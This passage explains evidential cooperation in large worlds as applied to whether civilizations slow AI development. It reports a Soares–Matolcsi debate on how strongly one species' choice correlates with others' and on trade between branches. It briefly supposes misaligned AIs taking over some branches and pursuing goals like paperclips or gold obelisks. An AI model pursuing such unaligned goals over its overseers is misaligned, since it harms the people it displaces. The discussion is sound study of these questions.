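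A group's influence in a compromise also depends on how much its members agree. Replying to the reader who proposed trade between branches, Soares noted that misaligned AIs wouldn't all want the same thing. For example, 1% of branches might survive, another 1% end in paperclips, and another 1% in giant gold obelisks. Species that align their AI also differ in their values, though Soares expects evolved minds to share more values with one another than with misaligned AIs. If he is right, slow-built AIs could form one of the larger blocs with similar aims, even as a minority of about 10%.

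### Counting one's own choice as evidence

Under ECL, people deciding whether to slow down can treat their decision as evidence about what similar species decide. They then have two estimates of the share, one for each choice.

Suppose a proportion *k* of species think enough like humans about the problem to make the same choice and get the same result, while 10% of the others slow down regardless of what humans do. The share of species that slow down is then *k* + 10% × (1 − *k*) if humans slow down, and 10% × (1 − *k*) if they don't. With *k* at 1%, those shares are 10.9% and 9.9%. With *k* at 20%, they are 28% and 8%.

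Soares and Matolcsi disagree about how strong such links are. Matolcsi argued that a human decision to help failed civilizations would be evidence that more successful ones decide the same, and so humans could claim part of the credit for being rescued. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says "I would do that too, if I were strong enough". The child and the firefighter may reason slightly alike, but the child deserves hardly any of the credit. Matolcsi answered that the comparison fails if the rescuers are genetic copies of people alive today, because the copies' decisions would be quite strongly linked to those of the originals.

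Each reply is plausible for a different reference class. Among recent branches of human history, *k* could be large. Among all technological species it is probably small, since most of them would have different minds, institutions and rivals. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* considers the extreme case of exact physical copies of a decision-maker. A universe crowded with civilizations would contain more of these copies than an empty one, so a person who takes the copies into account has reason to give crowded universes extra weight. This affects how many species the person should assume exist, but it doesn't change the fraction that slow down.

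A human decision to slow down would also be evidence only about the factors that influence such decisions. It could be a sign that creatures who reason like humans tend to see the danger and accept a limit. It would not indicate whether the safety work takes ten years or a hundred, because the people deciding don't know that. Only a finished slowdown could show that the work was short enough to complete.
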